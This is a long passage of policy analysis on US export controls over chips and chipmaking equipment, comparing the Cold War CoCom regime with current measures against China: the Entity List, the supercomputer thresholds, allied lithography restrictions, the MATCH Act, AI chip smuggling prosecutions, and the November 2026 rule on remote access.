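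The three chip companies worked with AMD, which had agreed in 2016 to license processor designs to a Chinese joint venture. The listing stopped AMD from giving further help but could not recover the designs AMD had already shared. The Pentagon task force had warned in 1976 that know-how could not be controlled once it was exported.

In April 2021 BIS added seven more organisations to the Entity List, saying they were involved in building supercomputers for the Chinese military or for weapons programmes. Three designed processors, and the other four were national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The Wuxi centre houses the TaihuLight supercomputer.

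Phytium, one of the three designers, presented itself as a commercial company. In the week of the listing, the Washington Post reported that Phytium's processors ran a military research centre's supercomputer, which simulates hypersonic flight. A foreign supplier looking only at Phytium's commercial business could have missed this military use.

Because the supercomputing centres serve universities and companies as well as the state, BIS could not block a centre's military users without also depriving its civilian users of American equipment.

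A list of names also works only if the exporter recognises the customer. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university that had bought under another name. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015.

### The supercomputer clause

The October 2022 rule added a control that did not depend on names. Exporters needed a licence to supply even fairly ordinary chips and computer parts if they knew the goods would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) and has a theoretical peak of at least

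- 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or
- 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. As an example of the volume, BIS gave 400 racks of equipment.

About 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips reach the 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops. A system built from newer AI chips reaches the 32-bit limit of 200 petaflops first. About 2,700 B300s are enough, while reaching the 64-bit limit would take about 77,000.

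The clause can also apply to chips that are individually slow enough to export. The H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so some 4,500 of them in one system would count as a supercomputer. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it told Nvidia it was concerned that the chips might be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer.

Under the 2022 clause, an exporter working out whether a sale needs a licence can start with the machine's size and location, because the buyer's purpose no longer decides the matter. A Chinese weather service needs American permission for a machine of that size, just as a weapons laboratory does. In 1976, by contrast, officials spent months asking whether Soviet forecasters could secretly run military jobs on a Cyber 76.

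A seller may still find it difficult to learn how large a system will be. A distributor that sells a Chinese cloud company 500 chips at a time has to judge whether they will end up in one large system. It cannot protect itself by avoiding the question, because American export law counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. The volume limit creates another uncertainty, since a builder might place the same chips farther apart and argue that they no longer form a supercomputer.

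### Why a civilian label is hard to check

An outsider monitoring a computer can see programs and running times, but these do not show what the work is for. The intelligence analysts who received Soviet usage records could see that a job had run for six hours, but to know whether it was a weather forecast, they had to trust its description or understand the program. Cloud providers face the same problem with AI, because training involves the same kinds of arithmetic for commercial and military models.

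A buyer can also meet every condition of a sale and still help the army. The Kama computer went to a truck factory, as agreed, and IBM's engineers could confirm that it was there. But the safeguards covered only the use of the computer, and the Soviet army used Kama trucks in the invasion of Afghanistan.

An AI model is much easier to pass on than a truck. A company can train a model for civilian customers on chips that never leave their approved building, then give the army a copy. No inspection of the chips would reveal the transfer. Some dangerous work may also need little computing power. Avellar and Grunewald note that a weapons programme might get enough from domestic or smuggled chips, so an auditor looking for unusually large users might never notice it.

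In October 2022 BIS largely avoided these difficulties for the most powerful AI chips by requiring a licence for every buyer in China. The difficulties returned with the January 2026 terms for the H200, because a licence again depends on whether the Chinese customer serves the military.

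## Controlling chip factories and keeping allies in step

A country that learns to make chips and computers can supply itself, so the United States restricts chipmaking equipment as well as chips. It can't do this alone, because European and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines.

### The Bucy report

The Pentagon task force that distrusted safeguards in 1976 also argued for controlling production. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired it, and its conclusions appeared that February in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Separate groups studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, belonged to the chip group. All four concluded that detailed knowledge of design and manufacturing did more for a country's military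 strength than applied research or finished products.

The report recommended concentrating on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for designing and making products;
- "keystone" equipment for making, inspecting or testing them;
- products that come with extensive information on how to operate, apply or maintain them.

Keystone equipment is the one specialized machine that a production line lacks when everything else on the line is general-purpose, so selling that machine amounts to selling the line. Bucy's group thought computer-controlled equipment often fit this description.

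The group also thought that engineers could rarely work out how to manufacture a product by taking it apart. A microscope shows a chip's circuit but not the temperatures, gases and timings used to make it, so the seller usually has to teach the buyer. The report therefore ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how actively the seller took part, with complete factories at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. Sales of products without operating data came near the bottom, and the group wanted to remove controls on most of them.

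Bucy and his colleagues did not expect to hold the Soviet Union back forever. They wrote that if both countries were improving a technology step by step, the gap would narrow whatever Washington did. In their view, the government could allow a sale once the buyer had nearly caught up, but should refuse anything that would give the buyer a sudden jump.

The companies represented on the task force stood to gain from this advice, because they could sell more products abroad while the government stopped their competitors from selling know-how. But the members of the chip group also knew how hard chips were to make, and their main claim has held up well.

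Congress copied the three categories almost word for word into the Export Administration Act of 1979 and ordered the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. The department produced the first list in 1980. Bucy had wanted officials to concentrate on a few technologies, but later editions ran to hundreds of pages.

### What a leading chip factory needs

A chipmaker builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It repeats much the same steps for each layer, with a different kind of machine for each step:

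| Step | What the machine does | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Adds a thin film of material | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Coating | Spreads a light-sensitive layer over the film | Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Etching | Removes material that the pattern leaves exposed | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
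| Implantation | Fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts | Applied Materials and Axcelis (US) |
| Inspection | Measures the features and finds defects | KLA (US) |

Lithography largely determines how small the features can be. A standard approximation is

smallest feature = k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the factory's process. An immersion machine shines deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through water and has an aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.3, it can print features of about 43 nanometres. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres, so with the same k it can print features of about 12 nanometres, even with an aperture of 0.33.

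A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by splitting a layer into several exposures, as Chinese chipmakers do, but this raises costs and reduces output. If a layer needs four immersion exposures instead of one, the same machines can print only a quarter as many of those layers a day, and each extra step is another chance to ruin the wafer.

Only ASML sells EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Each mirror reflects about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source.

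American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV, with money from Intel and other chip companies. ASML joined that work and spent roughly two decades turning EUV into a product that factories could rely on. Nikon tried to do the same and gave up. EUV is an extreme case of Bucy's argument about know-how, because a new competitor would need to copy the suppliers as well as the machine, and would have to learn from its own failures much of what ASML's engineers already know.

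### Limiting a rival's output

The October 2022 rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories that could make any of the following:

- processors with non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better;
- DRAM, the usual working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- flash memory, used for storage, with at least 128 layers.

The rule's limits on help from American citizens and residents addressed a concern Bucy's group raised in 1976, when it asked for better control of Americans who consulted for factories in communist countries. Engineers who install, adjust and repair machines pass on a great deal of knowledge.

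In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. It gives AI chips their memory bandwidth. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. BIS set the limit by memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

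A memory stack needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. HBM2E, which chipmakers were already using in 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres, or about 4.2 per square millimetre. Every stack in production when BIS wrote the rule was over the limit.

Memory can hold back production even when a country makes enough processors:

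AI chips produced = the smaller of (processor dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose an AI chip uses eight stacks of memory and two processor dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. A country with 1.6 million working dies and 3.2 million stacks has enough dies for 800,000 chips but enough memory for only 400,000. Better lithography would not raise its output until the country obtained more memory.

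The restriction does not cover memory already mounted beside a processor, so each H200 that the United States licenses for China comes with six memory stacks.

### What CoCom could and could not enforce

If the United States stops Applied Materials from selling a deposition machine to China, a Chinese factory may buy one from Tokyo Electron. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS quoted by Galeev and Sastry, compared controls by one country to "damming half the river".

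CoCom's veto was supposed to prevent this, and the United States used it to block its allies' requests for exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives annual figures for 1974 to 1977 that add up to 5,322 requests. Members refused 101 of these, but none of the 2,241 that came from the United States. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed.

The low refusal rate probably understates American influence, because governments could withdraw requests that seemed likely to fail. In 1976 the allies withdrew 29 requests worth about $186 million, more than the $162 million of exceptions that CoCom approved that year for all members.

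The value of computer exports that CoCom approved as exceptions to its embargo rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, when computers made up 63 per cent of all approved exceptions. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with short extensions. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than other members. Its delegates often could not explain why. Some foreign officials and businessmen suspected that Washington was delaying their companies' exports to help American companies.

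The allies could also take business that the United States gave up. After Carter blocked Sperry Univac's sale to TASS in 1978, a French company won the contract. American businessmen often complained about a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland, which US controls would have stopped. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the sale had probably already helped the Soviet Union make chips.

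Allies could also dispute which government had the authority to approve a sale. In the 1978 case of IBM's 370/138, which Gong describes, Japan took over the application from Washington, arguing that the computer was mostly made outside the United States. The two governments did not disagree about whether China should have the computer. If they had, Japan could have used the same argument to overrule Washington on an American company's product, subject only to CoCom's veto.

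### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules was a sale of manufacturing equipment. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the controls. A Soviet shipyard used them to shape submarine propellers, which can be quieter if their surfaces are cut more precisely.

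According to Galeev and Sastry, Japan's trade ministry had recorded the milling machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and the Norwegian trade ministry had listed the controls as spare parts for a civilian facility. The suppliers kept visiting the Soviet sites to update and adjust the software until 1984. The machines were keystone equipment in Bucy's sense, and the visits provided know-how.

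The affair became public in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with hammers outside the Capitol. In the 1988 trade act, Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling anything in the United States for three years, and barred them and Toshiba itself from US government contracts for the same period. Toshiba could still sell televisions and laptops to the American public. Marks correctly limits the import ban to the companies directly involved, while Galeev and Sastry mistakenly write that Washington banned all Toshiba imports.

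Marks cites an estimate that new equipment for tracking the quieter submarines could cost the Pentagon up to $8 billion. But Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is hard to say how much of that cost the sale caused.

Bucy's group had recommended cutting off strategic know-how to any CoCom country that let it leak. Congress punished companies instead, which did less damage to the alliance. Galeev and Sastry found no other evasion case in the CoCom period that drew a strong American response, and they attribute the severity of this one partly to American fear of Japanese competition.

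### The foreign direct product rule and Huawei

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the company designed many of its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. American rules normally covered a foreign product if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and these chips contained too little.

In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that TSMC made for Huawei, and the rule now depended on how TSMC made them. If TSMC used equipment based on American technology to make a chip that Huawei had designed, it needed an American licence. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS covered those too. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and shipped its last chips to Huawei in September.

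In the 370/138 dispute, the place of manufacture had counted in Japan's favour. Under the 2020 rule, however, a Taiwanese-owned factory in Taiwan needed American permission to fill a Chinese order.

The 1976 report called American control of re-exports ineffective except in large or highly visible cases, partly because the United States could prosecute only American firms. BIS has more leverage over a modern chip factory because the factory constantly needs American machines, spare parts and repairs. TSMC had far more to lose from a break with its equipment suppliers than from giving up one customer, even a large one.

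BIS has also enforced the rule with fines. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives after its competitors had stopped.

### The Dutch and Japanese measures

The foreign direct product rule is a blunt tool to use on an ally, and for chipmaking equipment the United States first tried persuasion. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China lapse, and ASML has never delivered one there.

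The October 2022 rule restricted American equipment, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell many comparable machines. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan then required licences for 23 types of equipment from July, and the Netherlands required them from September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines and some equipment for depositing films.

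Neither country named China in its rules or copied the American ban on helping advanced factories. ASML could keep servicing many of the machines it had already sold. The measures also took months to come into force, and Chinese companies used the time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some older ASML immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government began requiring its own export licenses for those models in September 2024. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries.

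### The MATCH Act

Congress is now considering a bill that would put a deadline on this diplomacy. Representative Michael Baumgartner and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. As drafted, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would work as follows:

1. American officials would identify the equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make in large volumes to the standard of the market leader.
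2. They would ask allies to refuse that equipment to those countries. They would also ask them to refuse all equipment and servicing to factories that make advanced chips or have links to companies such as Huawei.
3. After 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, they would tell Congress which allies had not complied.
4. The United States would then apply the controls to those allies' companies itself.

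For the last step, the draft lowers the threshold for American content from 25 per cent to zero. It also presumes that any chip inside a foreign machine was made with American technology. Practically every chipmaking machine contains chips, so nearly all foreign ones would fall under American rules.

The draft covers every immersion lithography machine, including older models that ASML can still sell to many Chinese buyers. It also covers equipment for making the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory. Its definition of servicing includes training, remote troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice, so it would restrict know-how as well as hardware. It would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own. A later amendment removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

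The sponsors also make a commercial argument. Ricketts said that American restrictions were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. American companies lose sales when they have to refuse customers that Japanese or Dutch competitors can serve. The allies may take the same remark as a sign that Washington wants to protect its own industry at their expense, as some suspected in CoCom.

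The MATCH Act would write export controls into law and, more unusually, give other governments a deadline. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* overstates the bill's novelty in describing it as Congress's first major attempt to legislate export controls, because Congress wrote computer thresholds into law in 1988 and 1997. The article also says the bill would make the controls almost immutable, which is an overstatement because the bill as drafted would expire after five years.

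*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. China supplies about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

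On 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was still suggesting that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The same article said the Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to try to stop it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House released the text of the annual defence bill that day, with the MATCH Act included.

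The United States tried something similar in 1982, when President Reagan forbade European companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licences. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within months. Five years later, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that such efforts had supported the view that the United States "is not a reliable supplier", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. A foreign manufacturer that holds this view has a reason to buy parts elsewhere. The MATCH Act's treatment of chips would make this hard at first, but would also give manufacturers more reason to try.

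### Did CoCom have it easier?

Marks argues that CoCom worked under better conditions than a coalition against China could. The Soviet Union and Mao's China chose to trade little with the West, so Western companies had less to lose. The United States also dominated the world economy when CoCom began. Galeev and Sastry add that China can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, and that it has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC. The Soviet Union had much less access to foreign engineers.

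However, today's coalition has fewer sellers to watch. CoCom's embargo list still had 149 entries in 1976, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland could supply some of the same goods. Only one company makes EUV machines, so Washington has to persuade only one government to restrict them. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. No neutral country can supply a substitute for either product.

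This concentration gives the Dutch government unusual power. Under CoCom, another member could often make a sale that one had refused, and if one member ignored the embargo, the rest could still withhold most of the other goods on the list. If the Netherlands decided to sell EUV machines to China, the United States could restrict the American parts in them, but other allies could not make up for the loss by withholding their own goods. Refusing to sell also heavily hurts a single company that matters a great deal to the Dutch economy.

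Supply is also much less concentrated outside lithography. Chinese companies such as AMEC and Naura already make etching and deposition equipment, and lawmakers took them seriously enough to try to cut off their foreign parts through the MATCH Act. For these machines, the coalition faces some of the same problems with substitutes that CoCom had, and it has far more trade to give up.

The record so far fits this division. The coalition has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 through a Dutch decision, without the United States formally claiming authority over ASML's sales. Immersion machines have been harder to restrict because ASML already had many Chinese customers for them, who kept buying while the governments negotiated limits.

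## Smuggling, front companies and remote access

Soviet buyers often got controlled equipment through front companies that posed as ordinary Western customers. Chinese buyers of AI chips have also used front companies, and they have rented chips located in other countries. American export rules did not generally restrict such rentals until November 2026.

### Soviet collection

The fullest official account of the Soviet effort is a CIA white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It describes a state commission that gathered requests from weapons designers and passed them to the intelligence services. Collectors brought in roughly 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year, and met about a third of the requests in full or in part. Separately, the foreign trade ministry used illegal dealers to buy production and testing equipment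 for Soviet factories. The CIA identified about 300 firms in more than 30 countries involved in such schemes.

The Reagan administration published these figures while pressing its allies for tighter controls. Soviet collectors also had reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors. Still, the trade ministry's interest in production equipment fits the Bucy group's argument that such equipment was worth more to a rival than finished products.

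Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, ran one of the best-known smuggling networks. In the late 1970s he controlled a group of companies near Los Angeles that bought American equipment, much of it for making and testing chips. His manager there told the manufacturers that the goods would stay in the United States, then shipped them to Europe, and from there they went to the Soviet bloc. Customs agents eventually opened one shipment and replaced the equipment with sand.

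American courts convicted two of his associates in 1981, but Bruchhausen was abroad and did not stand trial for several years. In 1992 a federal appeals court overturned his wire fraud conviction. The manufacturers had received full payment, and the court held that their interest in where the goods went afterwards was not "property" under the fraud law.

In the 1983 VAX case, smugglers used a real export licence. Richard Müller, another West German dealer, acquired a VAX 11/782 computer from the American company Digital Equipment through a firm in South Africa. The US Commerce Department had allowed the sale to South Africa. The computer was then shipped north. In November 1983 West German customs officers seized part of it in Hamburg, and Swedish officers seized more containers in Sweden. American officials said the computer was bound for the Soviet Union.

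The licence could not prevent this because it covered only the sale to South Africa, which the computer had since left. Washington needed two European governments to act on its warnings within days. A chip smuggled today is far easier to move than a computer that fills several shipping containers.

### How many AI chips reach China

All estimates of AI chip smuggling depend on indirect evidence. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) extrapolated from reported cases and other public evidence. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is discovered.

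In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that Chinese dealers had sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States blocked the H20. Much of that amount was for the newer B200.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electrical power they need, have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including the server around it and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. It would run about 750,000 newer chips if each needed 2 kilowatts.

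These figures cover different periods and different chips, so they do not directly conflict. A total of about a million would fit the estimate Feith cited, that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. But anyone who uses these estimates to judge the controls should allow for them being several times too high or too low.

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors announced four large cases between August 2025 and March 2026:

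| Announced | Accused | Goods, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people who ran a company in California | H100s and other Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Four people connected with a company in Florida | 400 A100s delivered, and later orders of H100s and H200s that agents stopped |
| December 2025 | A company in Texas, its owner and two other men | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or intended for export |
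| March 2026 | Three men linked to Super Micro | Servers diverted from about $2.5 billion of sales to a company in Southeast Asia |

The first two cases and the Super Micro case involved shipments through Southeast Asia. The Florida company had "Realtor" in its name but, according to prosecutors, never sold any property. In the Texas case, the company and its owner pleaded guilty.

At a rough price of $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024. In the much larger Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators sent at least $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. If that is right, one well-placed supplier can send more than dozens of small dealers, and catching the dealers will not reduce the total by much.

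The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Prosecutors were treating H200 shipments as a threat to national security while the President was preparing to license them. The two positions are legally compatible, because a licence lets officials choose the buyer and collect the government's share, but they are harder to reconcile for anyone who thinks the chip itself is too dangerous for China to have.

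Other governments have mostly acted under their own laws. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so its case depends on what the men told the suppliers. American prosecutors used the same approach against Bruchhausen.

### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

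Huawei obtained a large supply of AI chips without smuggling Nvidia products. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC had made the dies to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It cut Sophgo off after discovering that the dies matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

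In 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS reported government estimates that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million would make up to a million chips before packaging losses. The 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's total processing performance (TPP). Even after those losses, the dies would give Huawei several times as much computing power as 140,000 smuggled H100s.

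A chip factory can notice such an order more easily than most exporters because it holds the design, but the design does not show who will buy the finished chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore now requires a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip unless it has a recognised reason to think otherwise. It can rely, for example, on an approved designer or on a trusted packaging company's confirmation that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

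The November 2026 rule narrows these options. According to Morrison Foerster, they now depend on where the designer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered.

### A cap on most of the world

Investigating every buyer is slow, and the Biden administration tried to limit the damage from undetected diversion by capping how many chips most countries could import. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and then divided countries into three groups:

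- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries shared out a national allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s each.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely shut out.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the allowance. Companies that met security conditions could build larger data centres under separate limits.

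A national cap limits smuggling even when officials misjudge a buyer. If Malaysia can import only 50,000 H100s, smugglers there cannot divert more than that. But the cap also restricts every honest buyer in the country, and some governments resented being placed below the 18 allies. The Trump administration said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries and burdened American companies.

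*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law summary, says exporters had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025. BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

### Chinese companies abroad

The withdrawal caused confusion about an earlier Biden administration control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or in Macau, wherever the company planned to use them. A Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

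The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into its new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older one still applied. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, including to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company was in China.

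The law firm commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the way the administration rolled back the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they had already bought.

Companies on the Entity List can also avoid its restrictions by trading through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule on majority-owned companies that Beijing opposed would have prevented this, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year.

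### Using a computer without importing it

The May 2026 guidance covered chips sent to Chinese companies abroad, but a Chinese company could use chips without owning or receiving them. It could rent time on them from a foreign data centre and send its work over the internet.

The Pentagon faced an early version of this problem in the 1980s, when the National Science Foundation began paying for supercomputer centres at American universities. Defense officials wanted to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off these machines, because a visiting physicist could use a supercomputer on campus that the United States would never have licensed for export to Moscow.

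University administrators objected to policing their visitors by nationality and feared that the restrictions would spread to other research. In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, under which the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive protected the publication of results more clearly than access to a particular computer, so it did not settle the argument over supercomputers.

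In January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS confirmed this in 2014. An American company could therefore need a licence to ship a computer to China but not to let a Chinese customer use the same computer remotely.

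In 2009 this made little difference to national security, because few customers rented anything like a supercomputer. It mattered much more once companies could train advanced AI models in rented data centres. Southeast Asia was a convenient place to build such data centres for Chinese customers. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters did not generally need a licence to send the chips to Malaysia or Singapore, and the region's networks could carry customers' work from China.

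The House passed a bill, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, to extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told Congress that cloud computing gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS had already addressed part of the problem in its January 2026 licence terms for the H200, published in the Federal Register, which required Chinese buyers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. But the terms did not apply to data centres outside China that bought their chips without those licences.

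### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, raised questions about both smuggling and renting. It rents computing power to Chinese customers, using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. Giving Chinese customers remote access to the chips was generally legal at the time, but moving the chips to China without a licence was illegal.

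The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later asked Commerce for the case and opened a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

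Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had sent chips to China illegally, and in November 2026 it said it took its duties under American export law extremely seriously.

The case became a political crisis on 12 November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. The Singapore government then confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations by exporters, who had said their servers were going to Malaysia. The servers might have gone on to another country, and Malaysia said it was also investigating whether chips had left its territory.

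On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send them any item covered by the regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. BIS does not state in the rule that any diversion took place.

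BIS can put a company on the Entity List with less evidence than a criminal court would require, so officials can cut off supply before an investigation ends. Megaspeed's listing therefore shows only that the government considered the company a serious risk. Investigators would still have to show that it sent large numbers of chips to China.

### The rule of November 2026

The remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS, 2026), took effect under its own terms on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. Earlier dates have caused some confusion, as BIS's announcement is dated 15 November and the Associated Press reported on 16 November, the day BIS filed the text for public inspection, that the rule had taken effect immediately.

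Under the rule's main control, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know the data centre will supply a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. BIS will review applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

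Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips:

number of chips that reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

That is about 2,400 A100s, 758 H200s or 214 B300s. A Chinese company that rented 758 H200s for a year and used them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The rule therefore allows a company to do a good deal of research and train smaller models, but not to rent a leading laboratory's computing power at one site.

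The threshold is stricter for newer chips, so a data centre with older chips can supply more training compute before it needs a licence. This is because a B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, 214 B300s are only about as fast as 490 H200s.

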